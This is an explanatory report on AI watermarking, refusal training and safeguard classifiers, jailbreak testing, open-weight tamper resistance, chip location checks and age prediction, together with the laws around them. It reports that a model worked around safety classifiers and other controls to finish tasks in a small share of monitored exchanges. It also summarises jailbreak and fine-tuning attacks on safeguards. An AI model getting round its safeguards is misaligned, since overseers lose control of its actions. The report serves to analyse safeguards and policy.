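Watermarks are harder to protect against a determined attacker. Delbianco and colleagues summarise a 2024 proof by Hanlin Zhang and others that no watermark can both preserve quality and resist every efficient attempt to remove it. The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether an altered text is as good as the original and can keep altering it without reducing its quality. It does not show that watermarks are useless against people who lack those means or do not try to remove them. But the assumptions become more realistic as capable AI models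 without watermarks become easier to obtain.

A separate result limits every detector, whether or not it uses a watermark. Let A be the probability that the detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text, and let d measure how differently the two sources write, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. Then

A ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2

Detection depends on how much the distributions of AI and human text differ, which can be measured by their total variation distance, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the distance is 0.2, even the best possible detector, given one passage of each kind, will pick out the AI passage at most 68 percent of the time. Programs that look for typical AI phrasing will therefore struggle if models come to write more like people. A watermark increases the distance for someone who has the key, but editing the text reduces it again.

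### False alarms

Even at a rate of 1 percent, the effect of false alarms depends on how many of the texts came from AI, as it did with web filters. The table applies OpenAI's figures to 1,000 passages of 200 tokens.

| Marked passages among the 1,000 | Marked passages flagged | Unmarked passages flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, unedited | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 100, with a quarter of the words changed | 17 | 9 | 35% |
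| 10, unedited | 8 | 10 | 55% |

A company can choose a stricter threshold. In the example with 200 even choices, raising it from 234 to 275 would cut false alarms to about one in a million while catching about 95 percent of marked passages. Most real text offers fewer free choices, so a strict threshold would miss more marked passages. Longer passages allow both low false alarm rates and good detection.

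Watermark detectors have an advantage over programs that judge style, which are known to flag some non-native speakers' own writing more often. Text written without AI has no connection with the secret key, however unusual its style. OpenAI had a different worry, that a correct detection might unfairly count against people who had used AI to help them write in a second language. A teacher who treats every match as proof of cheating would punish whoever wrote the Polish essay as well as a student who had ChatGPT write an entire essay.

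### Who can check, and who shows the result

A company that restricts access to its detector limits both its benefits and its misuse. Aaronson writes that Google's restrictions on the SynthID text detector left it of little use to fellow academics who wanted to catch cheating. Anthropic currently offers its detector to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations, European civil society groups and some businesses, and plans to widen access. OpenAI will give researchers access to its text detector first, according to *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. It already lets anyone check images for its marks.

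The code lets companies restrict access to text detectors while unreliable results could mislead people, as long as experts with a legitimate need can still use them. Each detector works only with its own company's key, so checking one essay thoroughly may mean consulting several companies. Signatories must make their detection systems work together by 2 February 2027.

People are more likely to see a mark if a website reads it and displays a label. Google has said it will use C2PA metadata to show which images in its search results came from AI. Article 50 requires companies that provide AI systems to mark their output, and requires those who use the systems to label deepfakes and some published text. A social network that only hosts a user's picture has neither duty. Companies may therefore add marks that nobody reads, as with the old privacy signals.

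China and California give platforms a role in labelling AI content, so the law reaches beyond the companies that create the marks. China's rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on much AI content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and tell users what they find. The rules also forbid people to remove labels maliciously.

California's law, passed in 2024, covers images, video and audio from large providers but leaves out text. A provider must include a hidden ("latent") disclosure, let users add a visible ("manifest") one, and offer a free detection tool. An amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026 and required large platforms to show provenance information from 2027. Aaronson had hoped California would solve the problem of companies waiting for one another, and he was puzzled that the law exempted text.

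### The dispute over the mandate

Some critics object to the watermark itself. The technology blogger John Gruber argued that only the user's needs should influence the text a model writes, and doubted that a signal could be hidden in word choices without affecting the meaning. Aaronson replied that the model was already choosing at random among equally good versions, so there was no original version for the watermark to make worse.

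Aaronson is right about watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities, with a small qualification. If the same few tokens recur within one answer, the key produces the same numbers again, and the program may repeat a choice it would otherwise have varied. Google's researchers dealt with this by using ordinary random numbers when a sequence recurs. Gruber's objection applies more strongly to an older family of watermarks, which deliberately raises the chance of some words above the model's own probabilities.

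The more serious criticism is that the people the mandate is meant to catch, users who want to hide their use of AI, can evade it. Article 50 binds providers, but users can edit the text or switch to an unmarked model. The software that picks words, not the model itself, adds a text watermark, so anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. The seat belt interlock rule had a similar gap, but most people who use AI have no reason to remove a mark they cannot see.

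Defenders of watermarks accept that some people will evade them. The research institute Brookings thinks watermarking can realistically make evasion harder, so that people can identify most content from popular models, but expects it to be of limited use where the stakes are high. On that view, a mandate succeeds if it catches the majority, who don't bother to evade it. For example, a fake review or spam comment pasted straight from a chatbot would carry the mark if it was long enough.

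Susser and colleagues would stop judging individual texts and use watermarks to measure how much AI content a website or publisher receives, much as epidemiologists test wastewater instead of individual patients. A false alarm then harms no particular person, and researchers can subtract a known error rate from the total. But the estimate depends on how much people edit the AI text. Suppose a detector with OpenAI's published error rates flags 5 percent of the passages submitted to a journal. About 5 percent of the passages came from the watermarked model if authors left the AI text alone (0.04 ÷ 0.79), but 25 percent did if they changed a quarter of the words (0.04 ÷ 0.16).

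## Refusal training and safeguard classifiers in hosted AI models

Developers use refusal training and safeguard classifiers to keep a model from producing some output, whereas watermarks help people recognise AI output after it exists. Refusal training and classifiers work best on a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers and answers requests over the internet. The developer can examine every request and change the safeguards for all users at once, which the sellers of locked DVDs could not do.

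### How a model learns to decline

After its first round of training, a language model continues text in the style of the documents it learned from, whether the text is a recipe or instructions for a weapon. Developers then train it to behave like an assistant. First, people write or select good replies to thousands of requests, including polite refusals of dangerous ones, and the developer adjusts the model to make similar replies more likely.

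Preference training usually follows. People see two replies to the same request and choose the better one. A second model learns from their choices to give every reply a score, s, so that the probability of people preferring reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If a refusal scores two points higher than a helpful answer to a dangerous request, the formula predicts that people will prefer the refusal about 88 percent of the time. The developer then trains the main model to write replies that score highly.

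Collecting so many human judgements is slow. In 2022 Anthropic introduced a method in which a model does much of the judging, comparing replies against a list of written principles. The company can then revise a principle and have a model produce new comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes training that still aims to match the values in a written constitution.

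Refusal training gives a model tendencies rather than fixed rules. Unlike the rigid software Grimmelmann described, a model may take context into account. But it may also refuse a harmless question that resembles a dangerous one, such as how to "kill" a frozen computer program, or answer a dangerous question because it is worded unusually.

### Classifiers, monitoring and access tiers

Safeguard classifiers are separate models that screen requests, replies or both. Fable 5.1 screens for cyberattacks in two steps. A small program called a probe examines the model's internal calculations during every conversation and flags conversations that seem to concern cybersecurity. A larger classifier reads only the flagged conversations, and its result and the probe's together determine whether to block them. When a conversation is blocked on most of Anthropic's services, a less capable Claude model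 answers instead of the user getting a refusal.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It prohibits work such as writing ransomware, which helps attackers far more than defenders. It also blocks high-risk tasks that security professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a client's network to test it, because a classifier cannot determine who has permission. It intends to allow ordinary defensive work and many low-risk tasks, but it blocks some probably harmless requests as a "safety margin" to make dangerous ones less likely to get through.

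Some misuse is visible only across many requests, so when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it required business customers to let it keep their traffic for 30 days to look for new kinds of attack.

Access tiers deal with requests that are appropriate from one customer and dangerous from another. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. American officials reasoned similarly in 1997, when they let overseas banks have strong encryption that they still denied to most foreign customers.

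Users can see when Fable hands a request to another model, but Anthropic at first kept one set of safeguards in Fable 5 hidden. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it could release hidden safeguards sooner because users could not probe them, and that they caused very few false alarms. Within days of the launch, Anthropic called hiding them "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to notify users every time. Grimmelmann had made the same objection to software, that people may never learn somebody chose to block them.

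### What the safeguards cost ordinary users

Anthropic's system card reports tests of refusal training without the classifiers, using clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests in seven languages. "Direct" means a programmer connects to the model with no further instructions. In the company's chat app, safety instructions precede each conversation.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, direct | Harmful requests handled safely, app | Harmless requests refused, direct | Harmless requests refused, app |
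|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 96.9% | 99.5% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 99.2% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Opus 5 | 96.3% | 98.5% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.7% | 99.5% | 0% | 0.34% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the four models, refused the fewest harmless requests but gave the most unsafe replies when used directly. Anthropic traces most of its gap with Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs, and says its strict grading counted some replies as unsafe because they included practical detail, even though they discouraged drug use. Newer models are not automatically safer, and a business that builds on Fable 5.1 without adding its own safety instructions gets weaker protection. In longer simulated conversations about child safety, the model behaved appropriately throughout 84 percent of conversations when used directly and throughout all of them in the app.

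Classifiers require extra computing and make mistakes. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added about 24 percent to the computing needed to run the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. A later design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), needed about a fortieth of the computing of one of its predecessors and refused 0.05 percent of requests, or one in 2,000. As with web filters, most of those refusals would be false alarms if only one request in 100,000 were dangerous.

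Fable 5's safeguards were much broader. Anthropic reported that they took effect in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but a session can contain many requests, so that rate is not comparable with one in 2,000. The safeguards blocked almost all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while researchers refined them. In August the company retrained the biology classifier, and blocked biology requests fell by about 85 percent in its tests.

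Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that programmers could expect about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session from September. Part of that reduction came from the company's decision to let the model look for flaws in source code, which was a change of policy rather than an improvement in detection.

The safeguards also reduce performance on some legitimate work. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent. On a benchmark for scientific work, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 75.3 percent for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6 percent for Fable 5.2.

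### How long testers take to get through

A universal jailbreak is a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* measured resistance to such jailbreaks by giving testers eight harmful questions and asking them to find one technique that worked on all of them. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards.

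Invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours on Anthropic's first classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 the company opened an improved version to public testing. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and one found a universal jailbreak within about a week.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has recorded rapid improvement in safeguards since then. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI's testers needed 10 minutes to defeat some models and 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to defeat models released six months later. Bypassing safeguards took around 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful material. Davies credits the gains to developers' engineering work rather than to greater general ability, which accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in models' resistance. UKTN (2025) reports that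 AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

Fable 5 resisted jailbreaking for longer. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on it before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial. A contractor testing Fable 5.1 spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete, working software attack from that model alone. In four sessions, its testers did get such an attack, but a less capable model had supplied the critical steps.

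If testers have no successes in 1,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as three per 1,000 hours, at the usual 95 percent confidence level and assuming they are equally likely to succeed in any hour. At that rate, 10,000 equally skilled people trying for an hour each would succeed about 30 times. Most users are less skilled than professional testers, and a company that monitors accounts may catch some of them before they succeed, but a well-funded attacker can also keep trying for much longer.

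### An export control lifted after 18 days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, less than three months after judging existing safeguards insufficient for such a model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

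Anthropic found that several weaker models, including competitors', could identify the same flaws, and it considered the bypass minor. It nevertheless worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

This is the clearest example so far of a safeguard displacing a legal rule on AI. It resembles the 1992 arrangement for software exports, in which the government waived a licence because the product met a technical condition. The evidence is weaker, however, because the account comes from Anthropic and does not give the officials' reasons. The tests of other models may have persuaded them as much as the classifier did. Anthropic still asked for binding rules that would apply equally to all developers of the most advanced models.

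### A vetoed bill and the duties that followed

California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have regulated models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, argued that the companies' voluntary promises were unenforceable. OpenAI replied that Congress should make such rules, and other opponents feared liability for what other people might do with models they had published.

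Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller but equally dangerous models and give the public a false sense of security. He accepted that developers should adopt safety protocols, and he did not argue that company safeguards made a law unnecessary. The veto blocked the bill, but there is little evidence that refusal training or classifiers were the reason.

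Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law by the same senator. Since January 2026 the largest developers have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. A violation can cost up to $1 million. SB 53 left out the audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. It requires what leading companies were already doing voluntarily, but each company still writes its own plan.

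Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers test results for each new model and then decides for itself whether the model has crossed a risk threshold. He criticises how much discretion this leaves the company. He thinks most of its decisions are good, but disputes one about how far the model speeds up AI research. For biological weapons, he wants to know what test result would have led to a different decision. Chemical companies in the Responsible Care programme also graded themselves, and their record suggests his concern is reasonable.

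The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, deals with safeguards more directly. Its examples of suitable measures for the most capable models include filtering requests and replies, training a model to refuse, and releasing it to a limited group first. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act. The Act's duty to reduce serious risks applies whether or not a company signs. Anthropic's system card lists both SB 53 and the EU code among the rules its compliance plan covers.

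The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Outside auditors could make these promises more credible than if the companies graded themselves. But the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. It is too early to tell whether Congress will treat the Accord as a reason to wait, as the Federal Trade Commission treated the internet companies' promises in 1998.

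### Grok and the European ban

In September 2024 several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised the White House they would guard against AI-generated sexual images of people who had not consented. Elon Musk's company xAI did not join them. In August 2025 it released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting for sexual material. In late December Musk's social network X made it easy for users to have Grok, xAI's chatbot, alter photographs posted there. Many users asked Grok to remove clothing from pictures of women, and in some cases children, and it often did.

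The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted pictures of people in swimwear and underwear as sexualised, and did not establish how many of the images were altered photographs of real people.

On 9 January 2026 X restricted the feature to paying subscribers. Five days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. When Reuters journalists tested Grok afterwards, it produced sexualised images in response to 45 of their first 55 requests, while rival chatbots declined the same requests. An effective safeguard was evidently possible, but xAI had not put one in place, and users could get these images without a clever workaround.

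Within weeks, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. Britain had already announced a ban on "nudification" tools shortly before the episode. The episode probably did lead to the European ban, which was not in the AI Act amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The European Parliament and the member states added it in 2026.

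The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that it covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. A company may not offer a system designed to produce such material. It also may not offer a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that comes to light. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower of the two is the maximum.

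The law made an adequate technical fix a condition of offering a general image generator in the European Union, even for companies that would never have added one voluntarily. Regulators and courts still have to decide how reliable a safeguard must be to count as adequate.

### Whether company safeguards are enough

Spam filters are the older engineering fix most similar to the safeguards on hosted models, because the operator can update both centrally. But spam filters protected paying customers, while a refusal frustrates the paying customer to protect someone else, who may be a stranger in a photograph.

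Customers have already influenced Anthropic's decisions. The company presented its September release partly as a response to their complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggests this approach could become the industry norm. Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without 30-day storage of their traffic before a replacement monitoring system was ready. In Anthropic's own automated test, Fable 5.1 resisted attacks about as well as Fable 5, so blocking fewer harmless requests may not have weakened the protection. Customers have little means of checking this. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes the safeguards as a control that customers depend on but do not operate.

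Company safeguards can be faster and more precise than laws. Anthropic responded to a reported bypass in 18 days, whereas the European ban took effect almost a year after the Grok episode began. A statute could hardly specify how a classifier should distinguish teaching virology from helping someone make a weapon, and any such rule might soon be out of date, like the 1992 law on digital recorders. According to Anthropic, US government testers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Companies have reason to keep their safeguards strong, because a serious attack carried out with their model could lead to lawsuits and another export order.

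These advantages depend on the company making the effort, and xAI did not make it with Grok. People refused by a hosted model can also turn to an open-weight model. Capable models may also bypass safeguards themselves. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that in fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored exchanges, the model worked around safety classifiers or other controls to finish a task.

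Companies are better placed than legislators to decide which requests a classifier should block, but official pressure is part of the reason they have added safeguards quickly. Anthropic trained its new classifier while an export order kept its best models offline, and X restricted Grok after governments had threatened to act.

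## Open-weight safeguards, chip location checks and age prediction

Anthropic could respond to a reported bypass of Fable 5 with a new classifier because every request passed through its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control when it publishes the parameters. Anyone can then download the model, alter it and run it without a classifier. The developer cannot recall or update the copies, so any safeguard has to be in the parameters before release. Two other proposed fixes operate outside the model, by checking the location of AI chips and estimating the age of chatbot users.

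### Why trained refusals come off

Refusal training changes how a model tends to respond but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Someone who has the parameters can train the model further, or fine-tune it, on examples that answer dangerous requests, and the refusals fade. Fine-tuning needs far less computing than the original training.

Researchers have tried to make models tamper-resistant, so that their safeguards are hard to undo. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently defeated earlier techniques. Each step adjusts the model's parameters once, after the model has processed a small batch of text.

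An attacker may not need dangerous training data to remove a safeguard. Circuit breaking, one of the better techniques, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. When researchers fine-tuned a protected model on Wikipedia articles, the protection quickly failed. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

The older device closest to a model's trained refusals is the copy lock on a DVD. The locked disc and its player together held everything needed to show the film, and a model trained to refuse still contains the knowledge that the refusals are meant to withhold. Filtering the training data is more like leaving the film off the disc, because the developer removes documents on the dangerous subject before training so that the model never learns much about it.

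### The *Deep Ignorance* experiments

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI or the UK's AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their filter first searched every document for listed terms such as "pathogen". The strictest version removed every document that contained at least two listed terms, which was 8 to 9 percent of all documents. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the last phase of training to a classifier and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

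The researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology instead of testing real weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test that never showed the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, and their knowledge of unrelated subjects did not suffer.

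The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best techniques applied after training.

The attack was small in absolute terms. It used about 0.06 percent as much text as the original training (305 million ÷ 550 billion) and took 17 hours on two processors. If such a processor rents for $3 an hour, the computing costs about $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run a short attack could easily run a longer one. They expect the main obstacle to be a shortage of good material. The questions and documents they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous collection would be harder to assemble. Their experiment could not test this, because the attackers already had the documents.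 One successful attack may also be enough for everyone, as with DVDs, because whoever retrains a model can publish the result.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. This weakness matters less when the passage is easy to find, since a person could then read it without the model's help.

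Filtering also seems better at keeping facts out of a model than at preventing unwanted behaviour. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any part of its training data. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were also weak for their size and had not been trained as chatbots, so the results may not carry over to the most capable open-weight models.

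### Follow-up studies and the case for free release

Two 2026 studies extend the method. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text from the training data and, at intervals during training, also adjusted the model to make medical text less probable. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. This is a serious obstacle if good text is the bottleneck, but if the bottleneck is computing, it might only raise the cost of an attack from $100 to $2,000.

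The other study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), applied filtering to models trained on protein sequences instead of human language. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but not others, and the larger models, of up to 3 billion parameters, tended to lose more of this ability. This is encouraging because it suggests that the safeguard does not weaken as models grow. The study still describes protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

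O'Brien and colleagues call filtering a "promising layer of defense" and say that managing the risks may also require monitoring and other measures outside the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists training data curation among several unfinished lines of research, along with tracking what people do with models after release. Neither paper offers filtering as a reason to leave model releases unrestricted.

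Developers could still use the filtering of training data to argue against a law. Some opponents of California's SB 1047 feared liability for models they had published, and they would have had a stronger case if they could have shown that those models never learned the dangerous material. To make that case now, a developer would need tests on much larger models, with attackers who had to find their own data.

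### Locating a chip by timing its reply

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers send them there through other countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that investigators have to follow a trail through many companies and countries, and that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency responsible, has very few resources for this work. With a location check, investigators could get some of the evidence from the chip.

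In the usual proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and this one has to go there and back. If the reply takes t milliseconds, then

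distance in kilometres ≤ 300 × t ÷ 2

Suppose a company in Malaysia has bought a chip, and a server in Singapore gets a reply from it in 10 milliseconds. The chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be in Hainan or on the mainland.

A reply after 20 milliseconds would mean the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away. That range includes Hong Kong and much of southern China, but the reply would not show that the chip was there. An honest customer with a poor connection may also get an inconclusive result, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables seldom run straight, and network equipment adds delays. Servers therefore have to be close to the chips they check. Using several servers narrows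 the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

The location check times a chip's replies to a server, and a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. The method's weak point is the chip's key, because someone who extracted it from a chip in China could use it to reply from an ordinary computer in Malaysia. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline. The server would then record only that the chip had stopped replying, and an official would have to find out why. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that engineers have demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia's H100 chips. The demonstration shows that the timing can work, but it is weaker evidence that the key would be safe from a well-funded smuggler who has the chip.

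### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members introduced a counterpart that month. As introduced, the bill would have required manufacturers to include location technology in their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require some "chip security mechanism". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company statements, or timed signals, the strictest of the three.

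The choice matters because a timed signal measures a chip's location, whereas a signed statement relies on the company's word. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections need only be "periodic". A company that knew the date could move its chips before the inspectors arrived.

In July the bill was heading for the Senate's annual defence bill along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Those two acts are also meant to limit China's access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Senators were still considering all three in November.

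Nvidia, which makes most of the chips at issue, has said it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill forbids such things. The passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, so a manufacturer could still add one. But the passage does answer the charge that Congress would be ordering kill switches, and checking a chip's location by timing its reply does not require one.

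Whether the checks are feasible is also disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that, by Foster's account, they put nothing in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond to a reporter's question about it.

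Nvidia's next step supports Foster on feasibility. The company already had an optional program, Fleet Intelligence, for monitoring its chips. Prokerala's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will now require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States to use the program to verify their chips' identity and location for government audits. The news came at the start of December, two days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to a Senate committee about export controls.

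The timing fits the economists' model of a firm that offers just enough to weaken support for a law, although Nvidia may also have wanted to find smuggled chips. Nvidia can drop the requirement, which covers only neoclouds and so could miss a shell company that buys chips for smugglers. If Congress leaves the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill, the record of the debate should show whether members cited Nvidia's program, as NHTSA cited the carmakers' pledge.

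Location checks could also displace the export restrictions themselves. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that officials must now choose between broad restrictions and approving sales that feed smuggling, and that checks would let them approve more exports. This resembles the bargain over 40-bit encryption, except that a location check doesn't have to make the product worse for the customer. Like printers' tracking dots, a check identifies a violation but doesn't prevent it, so its value depends on officials acting on the results.

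### Using a chip from another country

A laboratory in Beijing can use chips without smuggling them by renting computing over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia, where the chips would pass every location check. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a new American rule aimed at this practice has been in force since 19 November 2026 and requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

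To enforce the remote-access rule, officials need to know who the data centre's customers are, who owns those customers and how much computing they buy. A timed reply can confirm that the chips are still in the data centre named on the licence, but investigators would have to get the customer information from contracts, payments and usage records. A government that relaxed its licensing because the chips were verifiably in Malaysia would have solved the smuggling problem but not the problem of remote access.

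### Guessing a user's age

ChatGPT users can give a false date of birth when they sign up. In January 2026 OpenAI began using a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals the model uses, including the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the usual times of day the user is active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user discusses. When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it applies the protections for minors.

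Since August those protections have been part of ChatGPT for Teens, which restricts gore, sexual or romantic role play and content promoting unhealthy dieting, among other things. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the chatbot is also supposed to avoid romantic language and any suggestion that it has feelings.

If the model mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult keeps the account, with the restrictions, and gets an email explaining how to verify their age. To do so, they send a live selfie or government ID to an outside company, Persona, which deletes it within seven days and does not pass it to OpenAI. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who resented having to do this to regain features. A teenager mistaken for an adult gets no such email and has little reason to report the error.

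The best available figure is for that second mistake. The Decoder, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported in March that the system had classed about 12 percent of minors as adults, and that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. Together, these figures suggest up to 12 million misclassified minors, though the true number was probably lower because teenagers who give their real age get the protections without any prediction.

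OpenAI could catch more teenagers by acting on weaker evidence, but it would then restrict more adults. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so for every 1 percent of adults the model wrongly flags, roughly 9 million people have to prove their age or accept the restrictions. The closest precedent is Britain's default-on home internet filters. Subscribers could simply switch those off, whereas an adult in teen mode has to provide evidence of their age.

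An outside test found larger gaps. In October the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported on more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after the August launch. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to teen mode over many days, even after the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. This does not give an error rate, because the testers may have behaved unlike real teenagers in other ways, but a system that misses a stated age is likely to miss subtler signs.

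The protections also had gaps on accounts in teen mode. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play, but it failed to direct the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where testers thought it should have. Parents received no alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts on which testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Alerts came only from accounts with weeks of such conversations. The institute, which is part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, gets some of its funding from companies whose products it tests, and says they do not influence its findings.

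### State laws on chatbots and minors

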